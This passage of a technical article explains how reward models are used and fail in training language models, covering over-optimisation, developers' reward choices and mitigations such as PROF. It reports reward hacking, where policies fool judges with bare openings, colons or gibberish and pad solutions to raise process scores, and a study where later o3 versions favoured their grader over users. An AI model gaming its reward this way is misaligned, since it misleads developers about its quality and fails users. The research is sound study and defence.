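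*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train Qwen3-8B, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but with RRM-32B its average score across general tasks, science, code and instruction-following collapsed.

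The likely cause was faulty reasoning behind the verdicts. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts relied on a reason that didn't match the reference explanation, such as praising an answer's bullet points when the real difference was a factual error. For Qwen3-14B, the figure was 20.1%. A bad reason can still lead to the right verdict on a fixed pair, but if bullet points are rewarded during training, the policy can learn to add them.

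To reduce badly reasoned verdicts, Lai and colleagues gave the reward model credit in training only if both its verdict and its reason were right. The share of badly reasoned verdicts fell to 14.6% for a 14-billion-parameter model, while training on verdicts alone raised it to 29.0%. Policies trained with these reward models also did better. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether each reason matched them, so part of the measured gain could be closer agreement with Gemini.

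Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps. A reward model can order every pair correctly but score the answers so close together that the policy learns slowly. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that existing benchmarks may be too narrow, and cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict its usefulness better than its average does.

### Why selection magnifies errors

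Suppose a reward model accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. As with generated tests, its usefulness depends on what share of the answers are correct to begin with.

| Correct among 1,000 samples | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Correct among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The reward model is equally accurate in both rows. When it accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct rise ninefold, but on the harder problems those odds start at only 1 to 49. For 69% of the accepted answers to be correct on those problems, it would have to accept fewer than 1% of the wrong answers. A reward model that looks reliable on problems the policy often solves can therefore be of little use on problems the policy rarely solves, where better selection would help most.

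Best-of-N adds to the difficulty because it selects the answer with the highest score. If one sample in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the reward model badly overrates, a group of 16 will contain such an answer 1.6% of the time, and a group of 1,000 will contain one 63% of the time. These rare answers barely affect pair accuracy, which also measures only one comparison at a time. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank a single correct answer above 15 wrong ones only 21% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, since they all include the same correct answer, but the true figure can still be far below 90%.

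### Over-optimisation

Reward models in mathematics and code have repeatedly chosen worse answers when given more to choose from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI worked out the general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many measurements to afford human labels, so they used synthetic ones. They treated a six-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the true standard and used it to label the pairs on which they trained smaller reward models. They then used the smaller models to select answers or to train a language model, and measured the quality of the resulting answers with the large reward model.

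The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and then fell. Over-optimisation is this stage, in which a higher score from the reward model goes with worse answers. The curve depends on how far the answers have moved from those of the original policy. Gao and colleagues measured this as d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The true score, counted from its starting value, follows

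best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · ln d)

where α reflects how much the early steps help and β how quickly the reward model's errors take over. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d grows very slowly with the number of samples. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score would be 0.90 at N = 16, reach its peak of 1.00 near N = 150, and fall to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000.

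Larger reward models and more training pairs raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, even the larger reward models did little better than guessing. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, like the one in the first section, mostly acted like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from that policy. These experiments covered instruction-following, and the large reward model was a stand-in for people, so any mistake it passed on to the small models would count as quality.

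In mathematics and code, tests and reference answers can replace the stand-in. Later work on reasoning models has found that the decline can be sudden. CodeScaler reports that one training run with a general-purpose reward model collapsed within a few hundred steps. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the reward from RRM-32B rose throughout, so it gave no sign of the decline. It is therefore safer to track an independent measure during training, such as accuracy on a small set of problems with trusted answers, and to stop when it falls.

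### How policies have fooled checkers and process reward models

Reward hacking is easiest to recognize when the rewarded answers are absurd. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model judged each answer against a reference. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only an opening, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge accepted as correct. It sometimes accepted a single colon too. The researchers then cut 20,000 solutions to their first sentence, labelled them incorrect, and added them to the judge's training data. The new judge almost never accepted an opening with no solution.

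Huang and colleagues, whose comparison of rule-based and model-based checkers is described earlier, had a similar problem with a small checker they had trained. The policy learned to fool it by giving a lone bracket or a string of gibberish as the final answer. Training had improved the checker's accuracy on ordinary answers, so it would have done well on a standard test. Checkers that reasoned in writing were generally easier to fool with such tricks than xVerify, which gives its verdict directly.

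Process reward models have a different weakness, because a policy can change the number of steps. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on mathematics problems with a reward that added the average step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to the result of the answer check. The answers grew longer and more repetitive, and their variety collapsed. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, averaging 0.70. Adding six harmless restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average to 0.87, even though the faulty step remains.

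Using the lowest step score avoids that trick, since the restatements leave it at 0.3. *Stop Summation* (2025) trained policies this way and found that learning was stable, whereas adding up the step scores made training collapse almost at once. Some hacking remained, and the project reduced it by checking answers on about a tenth of the problems.

Rewards computed by a program can also mislead a policy if the program checks too little. Ouyang and colleagues rewarded the coding model DiffuCoder only for writing grammatical programs, and its HumanEval score fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. Rewarding format, grammar and passing tests all at once gave 48.8%. Adding these rewards one at a time, once the model had mastered the previous one, gave 61.6%, still below the original 65.2%.

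Training may also affect how a model treats its grader more generally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more inclined to do what the grader favored. A reward model's mistakes would do more harm to a policy like this, since it might follow the reward model even when it had information that users wanted something else.

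### Using process scores only as a filter

Step scores can still help if they are kept out of the reward. Ye and colleagues had Claude inspect 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26.28% of those with the right answer. An answer check would give these flawed solutions full reward. Their method, PROF, uses a process reward model to select which solutions the policy learns from, while the reward is based only on the answer check.

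For each problem, the policy generates more solutions than training will use, for example 16 instead of eight. PROF separates the right solutions from the wrong ones and ranks the right ones by average step score, with a penalty for solutions that have only one step or too many. It keeps the highest-ranked right solutions and balances the two groups as evenly as possible. If ten of the 16 solutions are right, it keeps the top four of those and four of the six wrong ones. The PROF-POS version picks the wrong ones at random. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

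| Policy | Before training | Answer check alone | Step scores added to the reward | PROF-POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.5 | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.4 | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |

Adding the process reward model's scores to the reward worked less well than ignoring them for all three policies. The harm was greatest for the Llama model, whose solutions differ most from those of the process reward model's own family, Qwen. Filtering with the same scores helped all three policies. Filtering also worked with a much smaller process reward model, with which the 7B policy averaged 51.0.

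A filter is safer because a padded solution can't get a higher reward than any other correct one. Solutions with high step scores are still more likely to pass the filter, so training still favours them, but much less strongly. Ranking all the solutions together worked badly because wrong solutions often contain many sound steps. This made their average step scores misleading, and the filter removed too many of them.

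The filter's effect on the reasoning itself is less certain. When it dropped half of the correct answers, it removed 65.88% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% expected from dropping half at random. Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the policy trained with PROF and 8% of those from the policy trained with the answer check alone. PROF also needs more computation per step because it generates extra solutions, but it still led by almost two points when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation.

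### Are learned rewards needed where a program can check?

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the best-known case against learned rewards. For mathematics and code, the company used only rules: a comparison with the known answer, a compiler with test cases, and a check of the format. DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models there because policies tend to hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining them to keep up takes extra computation and complicates the process.

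DeepSeek also objected to process reward models on the grounds that, in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to decide whether an unfinished line of thought is correct. Models did not label steps well enough, and human labelling would not scale. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough in reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

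The company still used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness reward model was trained on preference pairs, and the safety reward model on single answers labelled safe or unsafe. The company added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the trained model's results on programming contests fell.

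One reply is that the program's verdict may be unreliable, as the error rates of rule-based checkers and weak tests show, and that tests can't distinguish between attempts when all of them fail. CodeScaler's reward model did better than tests in training, and SWE-RM worked best when combined with them. But both reward models were trained on test results, so they depend on the kind of check they are meant to improve on. PROF also relies on an answer check, which it keeps as the reward. This evidence therefore doesn't support dropping a reliable check.

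Another reply is that a learned reward model that compares a final answer with a reference has a much easier task than one that judges a solution without one. Moonshot AI trained two such checkers for mathematics, according to its report on Kimi k1.5, also from January 2025. In manual spot checks, the one that answered directly was right about 84.4% of the time, and the one that reasoned first was right 98.5% of the time. The company used the second in training. Such a checker can still be fooled, as the single-colon example showed, even if it scores well on ordinary answers.

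DeepSeek turned to a learned reward for problems without a final answer. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), it trained a model to grade written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and to list their faults. A further check tested whether the listed faults were real, so that the grader could not earn credit by inventing them. As the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek spent more computation on grading its hardest proofs and used the results to retrain the grader. DeepSeek had earlier given the need for such retraining as a reason to avoid learned rewards, but apparently considered it worthwhile here.

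### What developers report using

Technical reports on open models follow a fairly consistent pattern. The table adds three reports to those above: Alibaba's on Qwen3 (May 2025), Moonshot AI's on Kimi K2 (July 2025) and DeepSeek's on DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025).

| Model | Mathematics and code | Tasks without a checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Answer rules and tests | Reward models for helpfulness and safety |
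| Kimi k1.5 | A learned checker with reference answers for mathematics; generated tests for code | Reward models |
| Qwen3 | Problems that each come with a verifier | A reward model trained on human preferences |
| Kimi K2 | Answer checks and tests | The model compares its own answers using rubrics |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rule-based rewards for the outcome | A generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt |

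Qwen3's developers also had a language model grade answers against a reference when correct answers could be worded in too many ways for rules to check. Kimi K2's developers used results from checkable tasks to update the part of the model that judges other tasks, which is meant to keep its standards from drifting. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, found that the generative reward model for its M1 model favoured long answers. The company monitored this during training and readjusted the reward model when answers grew longer without getting better.

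For tasks without a checkable answer, the later reports in the table rely more on written rubrics and on judges that give reasons for their judgments, and less on a single learned score. A 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues describes the same division between checkable and uncheckable tasks. The companies behind the strongest closed models publish much less about their rewards, so these reports may not represent the whole field.

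Some developers now use rewards mainly to train specialist models. Su and colleagues, who built their own reward model with on-policy distillation, list DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, both from 2026, among the models that use this method. Separate models can first learn mathematics, code or other skills, each from a reward suited to that skill. The final model then learns from the specialists' word-by-word probabilities instead of a score, so a flawed reward affects it only through what the specialists have learned.
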